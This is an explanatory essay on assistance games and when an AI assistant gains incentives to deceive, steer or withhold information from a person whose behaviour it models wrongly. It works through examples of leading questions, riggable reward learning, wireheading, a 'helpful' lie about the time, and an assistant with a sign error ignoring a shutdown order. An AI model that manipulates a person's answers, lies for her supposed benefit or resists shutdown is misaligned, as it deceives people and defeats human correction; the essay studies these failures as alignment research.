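# Honesty in assistance games when the model of the human is wrong

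## How an assistance game works and what the assistant assumes about the person

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so the assistant does well by learning what the person wants, mainly from watching what they do, and helping them get it. Researchers proposed the model as a way to design assistants without having to write the goal down in advance. Its advocates also argue that such an assistant has no reason to deceive the person it serves. That argument holds only to the extent that the assistant interprets the person's behavior correctly. To interpret behavior at all, the assistant needs a theory of how people's wants lead to their actions, and that theory can be wrong.

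Assistance games are usually compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chat assistants. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. People then compare or rate its answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a paper on training an assistant for the building game Minecraft, object that this rewards an answer that fools the rater as much as one that helps her. They add that training for highly rated single replies discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, describe RLHF as one algorithm for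 solving an assistance game. But RLHF trains the assistant to maximize the predicted rating, whereas in an assistance game proper a rating is one of the person's actions and counts only as evidence of what she wants.

### The game

Two papers introduced the idea under different names. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, called theirs a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Their assistant watches someone cook, or click through folders on a computer, and sees everything except which dish or folder she is after. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the person as a second player with a strategy of her own. Their definition, often shortened to CIRL, has these parts:

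- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions a_H for the human and another set a_R for the assistant (the "robot");
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players, where the reward parameter θ fixes what the person wants;
- a distribution over starting states and values of θ, whose θ part is the prior, meaning the assistant's probabilities before it has seen the person do anything;
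- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which says how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ, but both the person and the assistant know the prior. At every step, both see the state, each picks an action, both receive the same reward, and each sees the other's action.

"Inverse reinforcement learning" in the name means inferring from a person's behavior what reward she is pursuing. A machine that uses it naively adopts her goals as its own. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that learned a person's morning routine this way and would then wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's reward, so once it has learned the routine, it makes the coffee while she washes.

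### Reading an action as evidence

Suppose that an assistant in a kitchen considers two possibilities, that she wants coffee (probability 70%) and that she wants tea (30%). She reaches for the kettle rather than the coffee machine. How far should the 30% move? That depends on how likely she was to reach for the kettle under each possibility. Say the assistant puts this at 88% if she wants tea and 12% if she wants coffee. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.264 for tea and 0.084 for coffee, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Tea is now at 76%. In symbols,

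P(θ | a_H) = P(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ) / Z,

where Z does the rescaling and π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the probability that a person with reward parameter θ takes action a_H in state s. Fern and colleagues repeat this update after every human action.

The factor π_H is the human model, which is the assistant's assumption about how likely each human action is, given what the person wants, what she sees and what the assistant has done. A designer has to write this model or fit it to data, because the game doesn't supply it. The model has to cover far more than the action the assistant saw. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the change in the assistant's belief depends on the entire human policy, because the kettle is informative only in light of what she would have done if she had wanted coffee.

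The most common human model is Boltzmann rationality, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "noisily expert" behavior. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β sets how strongly she favors better options. She doesn't always take the best one, but she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the two extremes. As β falls to zero, her choices become random and carry almost no information. When β is large, her choices are nearly perfect, and the assistant learns from them quickly.

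In the kitchen, let the right appliance be worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. The odds of tea against coffee then grow by a factor of exp(β) when she reaches for the kettle, and the same reach leads to very different conclusions:

| β in the human model | Chance that she picks the kettle if she wants tea | Assistant's probability of tea after seeing the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 54% |
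| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

β determines how strongly the assistant treats a person's choices as evidence of what they want. An assistant that sets β too high will be sure of conclusions that the evidence barely supports.

An assistant can be useful even with a crude model of the person. Fern and colleagues gave their assistant a Boltzmann model and no particular expectations about the goal, then had twelve computer science graduate students cook from eight recipes in a simulated kitchen. The assistant could open cupboards, fetch ingredients, mix and heat. With its help, the students needed 54% to 64% fewer actions of their own than an ideal user would have needed alone, depending on how the assistant chose its help. But Fern and colleagues chose the Boltzmann model because almost anyone acts nearly optimally in tasks this easy, so the result is only weak evidence about harder choices.

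### From two players to one

Once a designer fixes the human model, only one decision-maker remains. The person becomes part of the environment, a part whose movements happen to carry information about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the assistant's task is then equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. Here the part out of sight is θ. Solving the POMDP means finding the assistant policy π_R that maximizes

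J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of the shared reward over all steps t. Such a policy is a best response to π_H. It weighs acting now against waiting to learn more: at 54% for tea the assistant might do nothing or ask, and at 98% it might as well fetch the teapot. But the guarantee covers only a person who behaves as π_H says. The mathematics is silent about how the same policy will do with anyone else.

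Real people also adapt to the machine. Hadfield-Menell works through a case in which a person makes two office items, and a robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 from her own work to teach the robot to make a mix worth 4.1 more to her.

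This makes her actions harder to interpret. If she ignores the robot, one paperclip and one staple mean that θ is exactly 0.5, but if she is teaching, θ could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.55. An assistant can mistake one kind of person for the other. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, the person and the robot do better together when the robot takes a teacher's actions literally than when it looks for lessons in the actions of someone who is not teaching.

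### Where the assistant can be wrong

A human model or prior is misspecified when it leaves out, or gives no weight to, how the person really behaves or what she really wants. In the kitchen, each of the following mistakes could lead the assistant to a false conclusion about tea after it sees her reach for the kettle once.

**Her rationality.** Suppose she wants coffee but makes tea because she is half asleep and the kettle is nearer. An assistant with β at 5 is now 98% sure that she wants tea. Such mistakes don't always average out as random ones would. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that models of noisily optimal choice can fail when people are still learning what they like. If she is trying tea for a week to see whether she likes it, the standard model treats every cup as evidence of a settled preference, and after seven cups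 the assistant is very confident that she prefers tea.

**What she observes.** The assistant has seen a fresh bag of coffee at the back of the cupboard, but she hasn't, so she makes do with tea. If the assistant models her as seeing whatever it sees, her choice looks like a preference for tea over coffee. The CIRL definition excludes this situation because both players see the whole state. Emmons and colleagues study the more general game, in which each player sees only part of the world.

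**The prior over what she wants.** She is filling a hot-water bottle. If the assistant's list of goals contains only coffee and tea, no amount of watching will correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies and zero times anything is zero. A prior that is merely vague does much less harm. Fern and colleagues proved this for a simplified game in which useless help costs the person nothing. With a simple assistant that backs the likeliest goals, the expected number of wrong guesses per task is at most

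H(I) + KL(I ‖ I′).

Here I is the true distribution of goals and I′ is the assistant's prior. The entropy H(I) measures how unpredictable the goals are, and the KL divergence measures how far the prior is from the true distribution. If the prior is spread evenly over every goal, the bound is the logarithm of the number of goals, which grows slowly as goals are added. If the prior gives zero probability to a goal people have, the KL divergence is infinite, so the bound is infinite too and guarantees nothing. An even prior requires a complete list of goals, and Fern and colleagues concede that it is unclear how an assistant could learn that list from observation, since nobody observes a goal directly.

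### Deception, steering and withholding

Ordinary talk of an "honest" assistant runs together several kinds of conduct, and the research on assistance games has separate results for each.

Deception means causing a person to hold a false belief because doing so serves the deceiver's objective. For example, an assistant whose training rewards approval might tell a person that reheated coffee from yesterday is fresh, because she will rate the assistant higher if she believes this than if she knows the truth.

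Steering means acting to change the human behavior that the assistant will use as evidence about θ. For example, the assistant might move the kettle to the front of the counter and the coffee machine to a high shelf. The person then reaches for the kettle more often, and the assistant's estimate of θ shifts toward tea, although she knows where everything is and nobody has told her anything untrue. Steering can also be benign, as when the assistant asks "coffee or tea?", which changes what she does next and makes her behavior more informative. A good human model would account for the high shelf and treat her reaching for the kettle as weaker evidence than before. Steering becomes a problem when the model leaves out the effect of the assistant's actions on hers.

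Emmons and colleagues call withholding information "observation interference." An assistant does this when it gives the person a less informative view of the world, although another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward would have given her a fuller one. For example, an assistant might show only the water level on a coffee machine's display when it could just as easily show the bean level too. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy, including when it hides things, can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning probabilities that match how often things turn out true. She is less certain than she could have been, but she is not misled. This reasoning holds only if she knows the policy. If she instead takes a blank space on the display to mean that there is nothing to report, she may well conclude that the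 bean container is full.

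## The argument that the assistant has no reason to deceive

Advocates such as Laidlaw and colleagues argue that "assistance games remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function, not on human feedback. But they add that an accurate human model is essential, since an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real users.

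Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the CIRL paper, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from a flaw in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes a number called reward. The mathematics treats that number as coming from outside the agent's world. But a person who supplies the number lives in the same world as the agent, so the agent can maximize it by changing her until she always gives the top score. Researchers call this wireheading. Russell's remedy is to treat the number as evidence, possibly noisy, about what she wants. An agent that tampers with her then gains no reward and spoils its own evidence, a point Russell also makes in his 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* ("Hijacking the mechanism loses information").

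Lying to a rater is a mild form of wireheading, because it raises the score without improving what the score is about. The argument against wireheading therefore extends to deception, in three steps:

1. The assistant earns reward only when the person gets what she wants, so her approval is worth nothing in itself.
2. Approval could still pay indirectly, by changing what the assistant believes she wants. But an assistant with a correct human model cannot expect to move that belief in a direction of its choosing.
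3. Distorting her answers therefore changes only how much the assistant learns, and it learns less. A clean answer is worth at least as much to it as a distorted one.

### Approval earns nothing in itself

In the reheated coffee example, the reward in an assistance game depends on what is in the cup and on how much the human cares about freshness. Any stars she gives the assistant add to the reward only if θ includes a separate value for them.

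This step assumes that the assistant cannot change θ. The CIRL definition guarantees this by drawing θ once, at the start. Russell makes the same stipulation when he says that a robot that has to maximize the person's original reward function gains nothing by giving her a new one that is easier to satisfy. But people do change what they want. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and warns that the machine might gradually mold her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. If the designer counts whatever she wants at the end, an assistant can collect the full reward by talking her into liking reheated coffee.

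In practice, designers also cannot observe a real user's θ, so they cannot measure the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues could score their assistant on the true goal during training because a computer sampled the goal and simulated the person. With a real user, the assistant has only its own estimate of what she wants, so the claim that it serves the true reward depends on how good that estimate is.

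*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* disputes this step, arguing that an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. In the kitchen, "she wants good coffee" and "she wants to hand out five stars" predict the same stars on every ordinary morning, and no further rating can rule out the second hypothesis. If the assistant takes that hypothesis seriously, it has a reason to value approval after all, and so to interfere with how she gives it. A designer could give the hypothesis no weight, or could let the assistant learn from other behavior, such as whether she finishes the cup. Both options rely on a choice of prior or human model, because the form of the game does not determine whether the assistant has a reason to interfere.

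### No plan shifts the average belief

An assistant that works from its own estimate of what the human wants seems to have a new incentive to manipulate that estimate. If it makes excellent tea and terrible coffee, it would expect to do better once it believed that the human wanted tea. Calling approval "evidence" doesn't remove this incentive. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function, but the design still includes a belief-based constraint on the agent's actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. In an assistance game, Bayes' rule provides the protection.

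Let the assistant act first, choosing a_R, and let the person respond with a_H. The assistant updates as it did for the kettle, except that the human model now also depends on a_R:

P(θ | a_H, a_R) = P(θ) × π_H(a_H | θ, a_R) / P(a_H | a_R),

where P(a_H | a_R) is the overall probability of her response, averaged over everything she might want. Before she responds, the assistant can work out what it would believe after each possible response and weight each belief by the probability of that response. The factor P(a_H | a_R) cancels, which leaves

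Σ P(a_H | a_R) × P(θ | a_H, a_R) = P(θ) × Σ π_H(a_H | θ, a_R) = P(θ).

Both sums are over all her possible actions, and the last sum equals 1 because she must take one of them. The action a_R drops out, so the assistant's expected posterior equals its prior whatever it does.

In the kitchen example, the assistant starts with a 30% probability that she wants tea, and with β at 2 she reaches for the appliance she wants 88% of the time. Suppose the assistant first moves the coffee machine to a high shelf, which leads her to take the kettle instead in half the cases where she would have reached for the machine. After watching her, the assistant makes whichever drink it thinks she is more likely to want.

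| Where the coffee machine is | She reaches for the kettle | Belief in tea if she does | Belief in tea if she reaches for the machine | Average belief in tea | Assistant makes the right drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the counter | 35% | 76% | 6% | 30% | 88% |
| On the shelf, and the assistant allows for it | 67% | 42% | 6% | 30% | 70% |
| On the shelf, and the assistant ignores it | 67% | 76% | 6% | 53% | 59% |

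When the assistant allows for the shelf, she reaches for the kettle about twice as often, but each reach counts for less, so the average stays at 30%. When it ignores the shelf, the average rises to 53%, although what she wants hasn't changed.

So the step assumes correct likelihoods, and in particular a π_H that includes the effect of the assistant's own actions. It also assumes a correct account of what the human saw and of the mistakes she makes. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that a chess player who lost preferred to lose. The derivation also writes the prior as P(θ), without a_R, which again assumes that the assistant cannot change what she wants.

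The expectation in this argument is calculated with the assistant's own model of the human. An assistant that uses the same model to predict her choices and to interpret them will calculate an average of 30% even if the model is wrong. If it doesn't know that the shelf discourages her, it expects no gain from moving the machine. It might still move the machine to wipe the counter, and then draw a false conclusion by accident. The assistant has a motive to steer only if it predicts her choices with one model and interprets them with another that disagrees. For example, it may have learned by trial and error what she does when the machine is on the shelf, but interpret her choices with a fixed rule that leaves the shelf out. It can then foresee the 53% and take it into account when planning.

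### A clean answer is worth at least as much

The last column of the table shows why an assistant with a correct model would leave the machine on the counter. Without watching her, it would make coffee and be right 70% of the time. Watching her choose with the machine on the counter raises this to 88%. Moving the machine to the shelf brings it back down to 70%, because even after she takes the kettle, there is still a 58% chance that she wants coffee.

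In general, an assistant with the clean view can do at least as well as one with the muddled view, because it could always recreate the muddle for itself. Each time she reached for the machine, it could toss a coin, write down "kettle" on heads, and then act on what it wrote. This is the easy half of Blackwell's theorem, a standard result in statistics about comparing sources of evidence. The same reasoning favors steering that makes her answers clearer, such as asking her which drink she wants.

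"At least as much" is a weak preference, which allows for indifference. Suppose the assistant is already 99% sure that she wants coffee. It will make coffee whichever appliance she reaches for, so it gains nothing from seeing her choose or from letting her choose without interference. It will therefore move the machine if doing so saves it even one second of work.

Evidence also helps only if the assistant's prior allows for what she really wants, and the hot-water bottle was not on the assistant's list. Russell (2022) states the corresponding guarantee with this condition. A robot that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to the person "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior, where the support is the set of possibilities that the prior does not rule out.

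Rohin Shah, who led the 2020 paper that reduced the game to a POMDP, describes Russell's answer to this problem in a review of his book *Human Compatible*. Russell's answer is that the agent should give every hypothesis some probability above zero. It could start with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and add more when those fail to explain what it sees. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take more computation than anyone has.

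The remaining assumption is that the assistant optimizes well. It has to update its beliefs correctly and plan far enough ahead to value what it will learn. It must also expect to update them correctly in the future, because if it expected to misread the human's answer, it would have a reason to avoid hearing it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. In his view, the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems, so building such a system as an assistance game would not by itself make it much safer.

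Researchers have since made progress in training assistants for larger games and in theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. It measures success by "assistance regret", the gap between the reward the pair gets and the reward the best joint policies would have gotten in hindsight. Low assistance regret would show that the two cooperate well in the game as the designer has written it, but not whether the reward and the person in that game resemble the real ones.

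### Lies that help the person

Even if every assumption holds, the argument does not rule out every lie. Suppose the human is always ten minutes late and wants to catch the 8:20 train. At 8:00 she asks for the time, and the assistant tells her it is 8:10. She hurries and catches the train.

This is deception in the full sense, but none of the three steps gives the assistant a reason against it. The assistant lied because that was the best way to maximize her reward. It was not seeking her approval, and it already knew that she wanted the train, so the lie distorted no evidence about θ. Honesty has only instrumental value in an assistance game. The assistant tells the truth when and because doing so leads to better outcomes for her.

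Lies of this kind help mainly when the person makes mistakes. If she planned her mornings perfectly, telling her the true time would serve her at least as well. Real people do make mistakes, which is why designers use models such as Boltzmann rationality. The better an assistant models her lateness, the more precisely it can calculate a useful lie. An assistant can have other reasons to depart from honesty. Emmons and colleagues find that interfering with what a person observes can improve outcomes by communicating something that only the assistant knows.

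A designer might answer that people dislike being lied to, and that θ can include the dislike. The assistant would then lie about the time only if catching the train mattered more to her than not being lied to. It would be weighing honesty against her other preferences rather than following a rule. It would also have to learn from her behavior how much she dislikes being lied to, and since people don't react to lies they never discover, much would depend on the prior.

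### The same reasoning applied to the off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used similar reasoning to show that an assistant unsure of its goal will let a rational person switch it off. If a plan is worth u to her and she stops it whenever u is negative, an assistant that waits for her decision gets u or zero, whichever is larger. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this guarantee fails when the model is misspecified. In one of the paper's small games, the assistant has a one-in-ten chance of a sign error in its reward function. The error makes a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54, and the faulty assistant then ignores an order to shut down. The average result is a loss whatever orders the person gives. The earlier theorems do not apply because they assume that the assistant's posterior over θ is correct.

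Carey's result also weakens one reply to worries about the human model, which is that people could correct the model's mistakes as they appear. Shah considers a model that links what people want to what they do "extremely hard to get completely right", but finds such correction plausible because an uncertain assistant allows itself to be shut down. He adds that this may not be enough. Correction works while the assistant still doubts what it has concluded, and a wrong model can make it confident in a false conclusion.

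## Formal results on when steering the person's answers pays

The argument that an assistant has no reason to deceive assumes that the assistant understands how its words and actions affect the person. If it misunderstands these effects, it may judge that steering her answers is worthwhile or merely harmless. A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

### A leading question

An assistant has to book a holiday for someone and can ask her one question first. The reward parameter θ is A if she wants to go to the Alps and B if she wants to go to Berlin, each with probability 1/2. The trip she wants is worth 10 to her if it is the Alps and 4 if it is Berlin, and the wrong trip is worth nothing. If the assistant asks neutrally ("Where would you like to go?"), she names the trip she wants 90% of the time. If it asks a leading question ("The Alps would be lovely, wouldn't they?"),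 she says "the Alps" 99% of the time when she wants the Alps and 60% of the time when she wants Berlin, because she doesn't like to disagree.

Either way, the assistant does best to book the trip she names. The neutral question is then worth ½ × 0.9 × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × 4 = 6.3, and the leading question is worth ½ × 0.99 × 10 + ½ × 0.4 × 4 = 5.75. Four assistants with different beliefs about her answers would score the questions like this:

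| What the assistant assumes | Its score for the neutral question | Its score for the leading question | What it asks | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct probabilities | 6.3 | 5.75 | Neutral | 6.3 |
| Wording makes no difference | 6.3 | 6.3 | Either | 6.3 or 5.75 |
| Pressure makes answers 95% reliable | 6.3 | 6.65 | Leading | 5.75 |
| The correct probabilities when it predicts her answer, but "wording makes no difference" when it interprets the answer | 6.3 | 7.89 | Leading | 5.75 |

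The score of 7.89 comes from using one model to predict her answer and an incompatible one to interpret it. The assistant correctly predicts that she will answer "the Alps" to the leading question 79.5% of the time. It also predicts that it will then be 90% sure she wants the Alps, as it would be after a neutral question, and so will expect 9 from the trip. In the other 20.5% of cases, it will expect 3.6 from Berlin. Its expected belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.795 × 0.9 + 0.205 × 0.1 = 0.736, although nothing about her has changed. The assistant steers because it predicts that the question will move its own belief toward the more valuable trip.

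The assistant that trusts pressure asks the same leading question to learn what she wants, not to push its belief in a particular direction, but it is wrong about which question will reveal this. It uses one model throughout, so it expects to hear "the Alps" half the time, and its expected belief in A stays at 0.5.

As with the coffee machine on the high shelf, an assistant deliberately rigs answers only if it predicts them one way and interprets them another. A consistent Bayesian uses one model for both, so it doesn't deliberately rig answers. But if that model is wrong, it can still favor a question that steers the person's answer, as the belief in pressure does. It can also leave the assistant indifferent between a steering question and a neutral one, in which case the assistant will ask whichever is shorter.

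An assistant with a correct model of the person sometimes does better by asking the leading question. If she says "Berlin" despite the pressure, the probability that she wants the Alps falls to 2.4%, compared with 10% after a neutral question. Suppose that nine in ten people like her want the Alps. Then "Berlin" would be strong enough evidence to change the booking only if it came in reply to the leading question, and a correct assistant would score the neutral question at 9.00 and the leading one at 9.07. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the leading answer is not just a noisier version of the neutral one, since it is more informative when she resists the pressure, though less informative when she agrees. This kind of steering benefits her on average, so the harm in the table comes from the wrong model rather than from leading questions as such.

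### A prior that no answer can overcome

Now suppose the assistant has the correct probabilities for her answers but a wrong prior, with 99% on the Alps. If she answers "Berlin", it is still 92% sure that she wants the Alps after the neutral question and 71% sure after the leading one. The Alps carry a higher reward, so they are the better booking at any probability above 29%. The assistant therefore books the Alps whatever she says and expects a reward of 9.9. People actually want the two trips equally often, so the average reward is 5.

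None of her answers would change this assistant's plan, so it has no reason to distort them or to avoid distorting them. The same was true of the assistant that was already 99% sure she wanted coffee.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves a similar result for a prior that is much less extreme. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always place her block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of "wide", and a robot that starts with probability b on the wide shape ends with

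2b / (1 + b).

If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2. The robot then puts its block on top if the person puts hers at the side, and at the side if she puts hers on top. Either move leads to the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula is already for a person who never makes a mistake.

To fix this, the paper proposes a different human model, in which the person chooses her block partly to inform the robot. Under this model, she would put a block at the side only if she wanted the wide shape, and a perfectly rational person could convey either goal from any starting belief. However, someone who wants the tall shape and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot now gets the wrong result. The change makes the robot easier to correct, but the robot still needs a human model, which can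 also be wrong.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of the gap between prediction and interpretation. They study agents that learn what to want while already acting on it. A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that takes a complete history of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each possible reward function. The agent then scores a policy π by

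V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the outer sum runs over histories h and the inner sum over reward functions R. P(h | π) is the agent's prediction of what will happen, and P(R | h) is its interpretation of what happened. Nothing in the formula forces the two to agree. The holiday assistant that scores the leading question at 7.89 uses exactly this calculation.

A process is riggable if its expected conclusion, averaged over possible histories, depends on the agent's policy, and unriggable otherwise. The holiday assistant's process is riggable, because the expected belief in A is 0.5 with one question and 0.736 with the other.

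Uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires that the facts of the world, outside the agent's control, already determine which reward function is right or how likely each one is. A history can then only help the agent work out which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over possible worlds μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

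To illustrate the difference, Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker pays 10 and being a doctor pays 1. What kind of learning this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they are sure to agree, and only the career is unknown, the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent will reveal a fact that was settled in advance.
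- If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since each career has a 50% chance whoever the child asks. But it is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes banking right and asking him makes medicine right, so the world alone doesn't settle the question.

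Another example shows why an unriggable process may not be safe. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, the reward has a 50% chance of favoring white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

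Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable process over a richer set of possible worlds, so the two have the same best policies. This result is only partly reassuring, because the matching process may have to include strange goals. For the child with independent parents, the matching process includes a world where the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

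### Sacrificing reward with certainty

A riggable agent can go beyond favoring the easier goal and choose an action that gives it less reward whichever goal is right. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. If banking is right, the child would get 9 by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. If medicine is right, the child would get 0 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father. Asking the father is better in both cases. But the child judges each option by the career that parent will name, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

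Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy does better under every reward function that the learning process could settle on. An agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable, meaning that its actions can't change the expected reward function. A policy that does better under every possible reward function also does better under the expected one, so the agent won't choose the worse policy.

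Their Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions could be relabeled, by a map that preserves weighted averages, so that the agent's best policy would sacrifice reward with certainty. The proof constructs this relabeling for any riggable process. Since the process is riggable, two actions at some point lead to different expected conclusions. The proof picks new rewards under which one of these actions is always worse by 1 but leads to the conclusion that yields more reward, so the agent takes it.

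Whether a riggable agent sacrifices reward depends on how much reward the goals offer and how much is lost by rigging, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such agent does. The holiday assistant shows how large the incentive can be. It scores the leading question 1.59 higher than the neutral one, so it would still ask the leading question if that made the person 1.5 worse off in some other way, such as through a higher fare. Even without that added loss, the leading question is worth 0.55 less to her than the neutral one.

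### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a version of the parents example set on a grid of twelve squares. The father stands one step west of the starting square and the mother two steps east. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The agent receives a reward of 10 for taking the money if banking is the right career, or 1 for taking the stethoscope if medicine is. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither, it gives each career equal weight.

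They compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is fixed by what the mother would say if the agent simply walked to her. The agents learned by trial and error, over 1,000 runs for each setup. The table gives the values of the best policies.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
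| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, with each career equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the standard agent could already predict her answer, but it still walks over to hear it because its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. This detour lowers its reward by 0.4.

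When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking, because its rule gives banking half the weight until it hears an answer. The money is then worth 5 minus the penalty for a step. A consistent Bayesian could not stay ignorant this way, because if it were certain what both parents would say and treated their word as decisive, it would already believe the answer.

The result in the third row depends on Armstrong and colleagues' stipulation that the mother is right. The standard agent treats the parents as equals and goes to the nearer one. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and ends with −0.3, which is why its true average is only 2.45. If the father had been stipulated to be right instead, the same agent would have earned the full 5.2. The result therefore shows what happens when a designer leaves out whose answer matters. The failure in the second row doesn't depend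 on this assumption, because the parents agree.

These agents had at most ten steps per episode and a learning rule chosen to be riggable. The experiments show that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds the manipulations the theory predicts, but not how often designers build riggable rules by accident.

### How an assistance game fits the definitions

An assistance game is uninfluenceable by design, because θ is fixed before the assistant acts. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this approach "direct learning" in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to those it affects, to find what an agent might gain by tampering. They conclude that a direct learner's only reason to influence the data it gets from a person is to make the data more informative about what she wants.

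Their conclusion assumes that the data affects the world only through the agent, carries no information about how the world works, and does not enter the reward. The general assistance game violates the first and third assumptions, because the person's actions have effects of their own as well as revealing what she wants. If she switches on the coffee machine, the assistant learns what she wants and the coffee gets made. The assistant might therefore nudge her toward the machine just to get the coffee started. If its estimate of her goal is right, the nudge helps her, though it may make her action a poorer guide to what she wants.

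The definition of "uninfluenceable" is also relative to the agent's prior over possible worlds. The holiday assistant that trusts answers given under pressure satisfies it, because in that assistant's model θ is a fixed fact and her answer is evidence about it, with a likelihood of 95%. The definition does not require the 95% to be correct. It rules out an assistant that sets out to choose its own conclusion, but not one that gets manipulated answers through an honest mistake about how people talk.

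Everitt and colleagues recognize this weakness, describing direct learning as highly sensitive to the prior and the likelihood. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to supply it. (Armstrong has made a related criticism of CIRL.) The usual likelihood, Boltzmann rationality, describes a person pursuing her goal and may not describe one whose answers the agent has tampered with. In the holiday example, it might describe how she answers a neutral question but not how she answers a leading one.

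### Learning what she would have said

The counterfactual agent in the gridworld is an instance of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it is told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an hour's time, it can write the reward itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

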